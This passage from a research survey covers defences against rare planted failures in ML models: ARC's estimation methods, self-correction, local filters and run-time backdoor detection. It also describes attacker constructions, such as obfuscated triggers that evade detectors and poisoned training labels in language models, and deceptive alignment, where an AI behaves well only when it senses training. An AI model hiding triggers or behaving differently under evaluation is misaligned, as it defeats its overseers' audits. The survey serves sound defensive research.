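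ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an estimation algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers like those of Czumaj and Sohler. The weights are random and the inputs are normally distributed. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and some higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, without ever running the network. For networks of width n and fixed depth, it reaches the same order of accuracy as sampling with about 1/n of the computation.

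In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, although they often took longer to run because the code was not optimised. The algorithm had an even larger advantage for rare events. With a budget equivalent to N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. N samples would have only a 1% chance of including such an event.

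The theorem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns the average error over random weights as the width grows. It therefore gives no assurance about a particular network if someone chose its weights to hide a failure. ARC says its current methods rely on random weights because they start from normal distributions and track only the simplest deviations from them. In a trained network, particular complex deviations can matter much more.

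The error is large for the 20-trigger-bit network, whose total has a mean of −4.25 and a standard deviation of about 4.5 over uniform inputs. A normal distribution with these values would be positive 17% of the time, but the real total is positive only about once in a million inputs. In other networks, the same approximation could give an estimate that is far too low. An estimator that treated the 20 bits as independent conditions would get the exact answer, 2^−20, without running the network.

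Progress on trained networks has been slower. In 2025, ARC reported partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the output weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC studied three of them closely and fully understood the smallest but not the largest. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to the standard it wants.

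Christiano describes the program as two bets. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation of a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network. He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

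### A distribution fixed in advance

An objection from August 2026 is that ARC's theorems fix the input distribution before the estimator runs, whereas a trigger relies on the inputs in use differing from those in testing. The matching sampling principle assumes uniform inputs, and the results on random networks assume normally distributed ones. If the chosen distribution cannot produce the trigger, the true failure rate under it may be zero, in which case even a perfect estimator will return zero.

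Very low estimates would still be useful when the distribution can produce the trigger. If no input becomes more than a billion times likelier, the R-fold bound implies that a failure rate of 10^−18 can rise to at most one in a billion. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives such distribution shifts as the main reason for studying tiny probabilities.

Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes from its input that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles might not trigger the bad behavior, because other details would reveal the test. But an evaluator could define a distribution of articles in which the president's name and many other details vary at random. Some rare combination might trigger the behavior, and an estimator might detect from the weights that the model misbehaves when three internal signals occur together. The evaluator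 would then need only a distribution that contains the trigger and wouldn't have to find the trigger itself. When a listener asked why an ordinary distribution would represent the dangerous one, Hilton replied that all adversarial training has the same difficulty, since somebody has to think of plausible situations.

ARC concedes much of the objection. It says that the distributions in its training scheme must include some that nobody can feasibly sample from, such as one containing the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number, in case those factors are the model's trigger. It also says that practical work concerns structured inputs, and suggests adding a generator that turns random bits into realistic inputs. But the evaluator has to choose the generator in advance too, and the evaluation will miss any trigger that the generator never produces. ARC calls accuracy in every possible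 context "too much to ask for", because a context could itself be an arbitrary program.

Winer adds that ARC has spent very little time on real input distributions. He considers it safe to learn about them from samples because nothing has shaped nature to deceive the model's evaluators, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. That reasoning doesn't apply to inputs from an attacker, who can keep the trigger out of every sample the evaluator sees.

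### Whether the auditor must understand the network

ARC intends its explanations for an algorithm that calculates the estimate, not for people. An explanation might be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in some games. The estimator would give it a lower probability of winning those games, but would never report that it is not trying to win. In principle, an auditor could therefore use the estimate without understanding the network.

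The auditor would still have to define a catastrophe, choose the input distribution and have grounds for trusting the explanation. An incomplete explanation can make a dangerous network look safe. In the example of the 100 runs, suppose that an output of 1 means a catastrophe and that the network outputs 1 on every input. All 100 runs fail, but the estimator still gives a failure rate of 100/2^n unless the explanation includes the reason for the failures. The auditor should reject this network based on the runs alone. If the failures had a rare trigger, however, none of the runs would fail, so they would not reveal that the explanation was incomplete.

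Finding the explanation in the finished weights may also be infeasible. Hilton says that an estimator may need advice identifying a backdoor, because there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network has one. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm learns more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, white-box access would be no better than black-box access. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training by recording each piece of structure as it forms.

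This plan suits a developer checking its own model. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would have to rely on the developer for the explanation, or for a faithful record of the training. ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify an explanation. It says verification could multiply the computation by the number of weights, and it doesn't expect that to be feasible. A dishonest developer could therefore omit the part that describes the trigger. A high estimate may also be hard to confirm, because it may come without a failing input that the auditor can run.

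## Protecting each answer when testing cannot rule failures out

No test described so far, whether it runs the system or reads its weights, can reliably rule out a rare, planted failure. An evaluator can instead accept that failures may remain and protect each answer as the system gives it. If a judge can check every answer before anyone acts on it, the simplest protection is to withhold the catastrophic ones. But often a judge can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong. For example, a system that screens tax returns outputs the same "approve" for an honest return as for a fraudulent one that contains a trigger. Self-correction, local filters and run-time detection handle these cases by comparing the answer with the system's answers to other inputs.

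### Correcting answers that follow a linear rule

Self-correction computes the answer for one input from the system's answers to random related inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced it alongside their linearity test. Suppose that f agrees with some linear function g on all but a fraction ε of inputs. To find g(x), draw a random input u and compute f(x + u) − f(u). (For bits, subtraction is the same as addition.)

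1. The input u is uniformly distributed, so f(u) differs from g(u) with probability at most ε.
2. The input x + u is also uniformly distributed, whatever x is, so f(x + u) differs from g(x + u) with probability at most ε.
3. If both values are right, the result is g(x + u) − g(u), which equals g(x) because g is linear.

The result is therefore wrong with probability at most 2ε. This holds for every x, including those on which f itself is wrong, because the two queries almost never land on x.

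With ε = 1%, a single computation is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with fresh random inputs and taking the majority result reduces the error quickly:

| Votes | Queries | Chance of a wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.008% |
| 11 | 22 | 3 in 100 million |
| 21 | 42 | 6 in 100 trillion |

At 100 million requests a day, 11 votes would allow up to about three wrong answers a day, and 21 votes would allow up to about one every 450 years.

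If f passes the 900-query linearity test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. Self-correction then gives the right answer even on a single corrupted input that the test missed. The remaining risk is that the test accepted a function much farther from linear, in which case extra votes may not help.

An evaluator can also draw the random inputs once and reuse them. When ε = 1%, a majority of k votes is wrong with probability at most 0.28^k. For k = 57, these probabilities add up to about 4% over all 2^100 inputs, so the same 57 random inputs have at least a 96% chance of giving the right answer on every input. If the evaluator stores the values f(u), each answer takes 57 new queries. The developer must not know the random inputs when building the system.

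Each query must be uniformly distributed on its own. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but errs on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a corrector uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then to add the two results. This works if the errors are scattered at random. But an attacker could make the program fail whenever its first argument is one particular x. Only one input in n would be wrong, yet every vote on a sum that starts with x would include a corrupted call. The linear method avoids this because neither of its queries, taken alone, depends on x.

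### Models that may hide a trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues extend self-correction to machine learning models from untrusted suppliers. In one of their examples, a tax authority buys a model that identifies fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy. The supplier has planted a backdoor, so that a small secret change to the address on any return makes the model approve it. The supplier can sell this change to tax evaders. Cryptographers have shown that a supplier can hide some backdoors so well that no efficient test can find them.

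The proposed defense, backdoor mitigation, gives each input a canonical label without looking for the trigger. This label depends on the true data and the defender's method, but not on which model the supplier delivered. The mitigator's answer must be essentially the same as the canonical label for every model that is accurate enough on average and for every input, including one chosen by the attacker.

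The canonical label must be accurate on average, but it can be wrong on some inputs. If the correct answer on an input is an exception to a linear rule, the mitigator still returns roughly the rule's answer.

The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with an ordinary sample of labeled inputs. It also requires the true answers to be close to a known type of rule, under an input distribution that the attacker doesn't control. The buyer usually has to assume this second condition.

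For a rule that is linear in n real numbers, the simple method breaks down. If the allowed inputs form a bounded convex region, such as a ball, then subtracting a random input from x gives a point that isn't uniformly distributed and may lie outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues use a line through x instead:

1. Draw a point a uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a second point b on the line from x through a, with probabilities chosen so that b is also uniformly distributed in the region.
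3. Query the model at a and b, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x.
4. Repeat, and take the median result.

Drawing b uniformly from the line would be a mistake. If x is the center of a 100-dimensional ball, a point drawn uniformly from a radius is within half a radius of the center half the time. But that inner region contains only 2^−100 of the ball's volume, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy.

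The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labeled data, whereas learning a linear rule takes at least about n samples. But extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of up to 20n. With 100 input numbers, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs for the mitigator to be accurate to within 1 on all of them. An attacker can control the answer within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a version that also uses labeled data magnifies errors less and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer.

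Polynomials of degree k need k + 1 points on the line, and errors grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k, leaving out constants. For a quadratic rule in 100 variables (k = 2, n = 100), the factor is about 160,000.

The last class consists of yes/no rules on uniformly random bits. Any such rule is a weighted sum of parities, where each parity records whether some subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. Goldwasser and colleagues require every nonzero weight to have size at least τ. This includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits. Every sufficiently accurate model must correlate with the parities that make up the true rule, so the mitigator queries the model to list them and then estimates their weights from its own labeled data. The resulting function depends on the supplier's model only through this list, which is almost certain to be the same for every sufficiently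 accurate model.

Mitigation can be much faster than learning the rule. For rules that depend on up to log₂ n bits, the mitigator takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from random samples. But the model must be very accurate. For 64-bit inputs and rules that depend on up to six bits, the theorem requires an error rate of at most one in 147,456. To exclude higher rates with 95% confidence, the buyer needs to test the model on about 442,000 labeled inputs and find no errors.

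### Why mitigation needs an assumption about the inputs

The buyer could always ignore the supplied model and train a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes less work. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that no mitigator can save much work under every input distribution:

1. Give the mitigator an honest model. Its queries now return true labels, so the mitigator acts as a learning algorithm that can choose its own examples.
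2. A learner with no model can imitate it. The learner draws a labeled sample large enough to represent the distribution, and treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution.
3. The learner answers each of the mitigator's queries from the sample. It can answer queries outside the sample arbitrarily, because those inputs never occur in the pretended distribution.
4. A function that is accurate on the sample is then nearly as accurate on the real distribution.

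The learner does about as much computing as the mitigator. This argument doesn't apply to a mitigator designed for uniform inputs, because a finite sample from a huge set of inputs is very different from the uniform distribution.

A fixed distribution isn't enough if the true answers have no structure. When every label is an independent coin flip, the labels of other inputs contain no information about the label of the input the attacker chose. The requirement "never produces a catastrophic output" has the same weakness because it doesn't connect a system's answers on different inputs. A chatbot's correct answers surely have some structure, but nobody can state it as a linear rule or a short list of parities.

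### Filters that enforce smoothness

Sometimes the requirement itself connects the answers. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) studies an example from data privacy. A hospital holds a sensitive dataset x, and a client submits a program f to learn f(x). If adding or removing one person changes f by at most 1, f is called Lipschitz, and the hospital can hide each person's influence by adding random noise of typical size b to the result. The value of b determines how strong the protection is.

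A dishonest client can submit a program that returns 10b if a particular person has an illness and 0 otherwise. The noise is then too small to hide the answer. With the standard type of noise, Laplace noise of scale b, a client who guesses "ill" whenever the result is above 5b is right 99.7% of the time.

A test of average smoothness would catch this program, because its output jumps on many possible datasets. But if the client already knows everybody else's data, a different program can return 10b on one dataset and 0 on all others. With 100 yes/no entries, that second program is 2^−100 away from a smooth function, so a tester would almost certainly accept it, even though the one dataset on which it fails may be the real one.

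A local filter stands between the program and the hospital. When the hospital asks for the value at x, the filter queries f at x and at nearby inputs, then returns g(x). A fixed random seed determines the function g, so the answers are consistent regardless of their number or order. With high probability over the seed, g is Lipschitz on every input. If f is already Lipschitz, the filter leaves it unchanged.

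The filter that measures changes by Hamming distance works as follows:

1. Call two inputs a violating pair if their values differ by more than the number of steps between them.
2. Pair up inputs from violating pairs, using each input at most once, until no two unpaired inputs violate the condition.
3. Keep the values of all unpaired inputs, which are now consistent with one another.
4. Give each paired input a new value that fits the values kept.

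Any repair has to change the value of at least one input in each pair, and the filter changes at most two, so it changes at most twice as many values as necessary. A local algorithm works out whether x has a partner by exploring only part of the surrounding inputs, so the filter doesn't need to construct the whole pairing.

The number of queries the filter needs depends on the range of f. If f takes values from 0 to r, two inputs can form a violating pair only if they are fewer than r steps apart. With 100 input bits, about 167,000 inputs are within three steps of a given one, and about 2 trillion are within nine. The filter needs about n^O(r) queries for n-bit inputs. Another filter, which keeps the average size of the changes small, needs about n^O(r log r).

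Lange, Linder and colleagues prove that any filter needs at least (n/r)^Ω(r) queries in the worst case, even if it is allowed to fail with constant probability. When r is proportional to n, this is exponential in n. The proof turns a filter into a distribution-free tester, which draws inputs from the unknown distribution D and rejects if the filter changes any of their values. If a function is far from Lipschitz under D, the filter must change its values on many inputs. As in the argument for monotonicity, the hard cases consist of hidden pairs of inputs. In each pair, f is 0 on one input and r on the other, and the tester can't easily tell whether the two are r steps apart, which is allowed, or only r − 1.

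For programs with a large range, the same researchers use binary search. They repeatedly check whether f(x) is above some value, limiting the range to an interval around that value before filtering. The total computation grows faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential, and the noise increases only by a logarithmic factor.

*Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that protects privacy for every program, though it can refuse to answer. It runs the program only on the real dataset and on versions with a few records removed. The method can handle an unlimited range of possible records, but the number it may have to remove grows as log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of a privacy failure. With a constant of 1, common privacy settings and δ = one in a million, that number is about 14. There are about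 10^31 ways to remove 14 records from a dataset of 1,000 people. Linder and colleagues also prove lower bounds that leave little room for improvement.

Filters for classifiers involve a similar choice between smoothness and accuracy. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) uses a local corrector that reverses a classifier's answer on isolated points, where most random nearby points have the opposite label. The corrector uses the same fixed seed for every input, as with the 57 reusable votes. Reversing these answers suits halfspaces because they have no isolated points.

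Other rules can contain narrow regions that are correct. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives the example of a thin band between two parallel planes, which the corrector would erase completely. If the band contained the only inputs that a safety filter should block, the corrected filter would block nothing. For normally distributed data, the paper's new algorithm instead learns a classifier that small changes to an input rarely fool. The algorithm's running time is a power of the number of input dimensions, and the exponent can be very large.

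The same paper describes another recent approach, testable sanitization, which works for any input distribution. The algorithm receives a classifier that supposedly resists small changes to its inputs, and must either reject it or return a similar one that does resist them. However, the guarantee is weaker. With 10,000 input dimensions, the new classifier is only guaranteed to resist changes about 100 times smaller than those the original was supposed to resist.

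### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less than a corrected answer. Their defender only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define success by a game, for a class of yes/no functions that both sides know:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and a function f from the class.
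2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that gives the opposite answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*. The defender sees a full description of the function, can draw random inputs from D, and must say which case it is.

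The random trigger makes defense possible. Suppose that each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input, and that the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker can let f output 1 on x* and let f* output 1 on some other random input, which in effect removes a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender sees a function with a single 1 in a random place and an input on which that function outputs 0, so no defender can do better than guess.

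The detector of Christiano and colleagues tries to predict how f would answer the input it has received, without trusting the answer it was given:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the given function.
2. Use a learning method to predict the answer on the suspicious input from these examples alone.
3. Repeat many times with fresh examples, and raise an alarm if most predictions disagree with the given function.

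If the given function is f*, each set of examples has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, so most sets look as if they came from f. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which measures how many examples learning needs. Given m − 1 examples, the best learning methods mispredict a random input with probability at most d/m. This bound applies to x* because the game drew x* at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the learner does badly.

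The detector wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can limit any detector's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. (Guessing wins half the time.) Reliable detection is therefore possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

This is the opposite of testing, where rarer failures are harder to find. For halfspaces on 100 input bits, d is 101. The table compares the detector's chance of winning with the number of clean queries needed to rule out a failure rate.

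| Failure rate ε | Queries to exclude it | Detector wins at least | No detector can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 99.9998% | 99.999995% |

If a function differs from a simple one on very few inputs, comparing it with a simple approximation learned from examples reveals the differences. If the differences are common, the examples contain them and the learner may copy them.

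These percentages make the guarantee look stronger than it is in practice, because the game presents a trigger half the time. With a failure rate of one in a million, the bound allows false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, or 1,000 for every real trigger. Each vote uses 200,000 examples, and the proof uses over a thousand votes, so a single check may take more runs than the 3 million needed to test the system.

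A detector that uses fewer resources could be trained once on 10,000 examples. It would flag at most about 1% of ordinary inputs and miss at most about 2% of triggers. If the failure rate were one in a billion, a detector trained on the same 10,000 examples would miss at most about 1% of triggers.

### Where run-time detection breaks down

The halfspace example has an unusually small VC dimension. Suppose instead that a large neural network belongs to a class with a VC dimension of a billion. At a failure rate of one in a million, no detector can guarantee more than an even chance of winning. Reaching 99.85% again would require a failure rate as low as one in 10 trillion, and each vote would need 2 trillion examples.

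Computing time is another obstacle. The learning method behind the general bound takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient detector exists for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn, but not for the class of all circuits of polynomial size. That result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that two with identical behavior become indistinguishable. The attacker proceeds as follows:

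1. Choose a function whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without a secret key, and scramble the program that computes it.
2. After seeing x*, reverse the output on x* alone. Remove the information that would reveal the original output there, and scramble the program again.

Because the outputs on other inputs don't help to predict the output on x* and the scrambling hides the special case, no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing. With n-bit inputs, the failure rate is only 2^−n, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win. But this rarity doesn't help a defender with realistic computing power when the class is rich enough to hide the change.

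For some classes of functions, a detector can inspect how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. For uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues' detector raises an alarm if the input reaches an improbable leaf. It needs no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts false alarms on 1% of inputs. The rule then flags any leaf reached by fewer than one input in 100,000, which is any leaf whose path checks 17 or more different bits. A tree that fails only when 20 particular bits are all 1 has to check all 20 before failing, so the rule flags every input that causes the failure.

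The same idea doesn't carry over easily to other kinds of program. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input. The attacker has designed the formula so that each part receives only common combinations of values, so a detector that checks individual parts for improbable activity would find nothing.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. They point out that the trigger need not be random in that case. Learning a copy may not help either, because a similar learning process produced the bad behavior. They see more promise in methods that examine how a system reaches its answer, and in giving the defender more information about how training produced the system.

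### Triggers learned from poisoned data

The scrambled circuit requires an attacker who can write the program directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model must learn from those labels which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

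Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and about half of all lists counted as triggers. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. In another version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, although the attacked models had partly memorised their training examples.

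The result assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and getting them is the main difficulty when failures are rare. At a failure rate of one in a million, collecting 10,000 examples by random sampling would take 10 billion queries. Kaneko also tried an existing method that uses the model's weights to search for likely triggers. For triggers that require one or two particular strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

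### What each method asks of the defender

The three approaches make different assumptions, and an evaluator can't combine the favorable parts of each.

| | Self-correction and mitigation | Local filters | Run-time detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | The right answers nearly follow a known type of rule, and the system is accurate on average | The requirement limits how much nearby answers may differ | The function belongs to a class with VC dimension well below 1/ε |
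| Who may pick the bad input | An attacker | An attacker | Chance |
| Cost per answer | 2 queries per vote for a linear rule | About n^O(r) queries for range r | About 1/(5ε) examples per vote |
| What the defender must learn | Nothing for linear rules and polynomials, a list of parities and their weights for other rules | Nothing | How to predict the function's usual answers |
| What the user receives | A canonical answer | An answer from a smooth function | The original answer or an alarm |

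Goldwasser and colleagues note that their model nearly reverses the assumptions of the detection game. In their model, the distribution occurs naturally and the attacker chooses the input. In the game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function, and the trigger is random. A buyer who suspects the supplier should assume that the supplier will also choose the input, as in the tax example. The detection guarantee doesn't cover that case, even if the supplied model's VC dimension is small.

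A local filter is the only one of the three that needs no assumption about the system. But it guarantees only smoothness, and a smooth function can still give the wrong answer everywhere. This is acceptable for the hospital, because smoothness protects its patients and a wrong answer harms only the dishonest client. For a model that approves tax returns or controls a machine, a smooth but wrong answer may be as harmful as the original failure.
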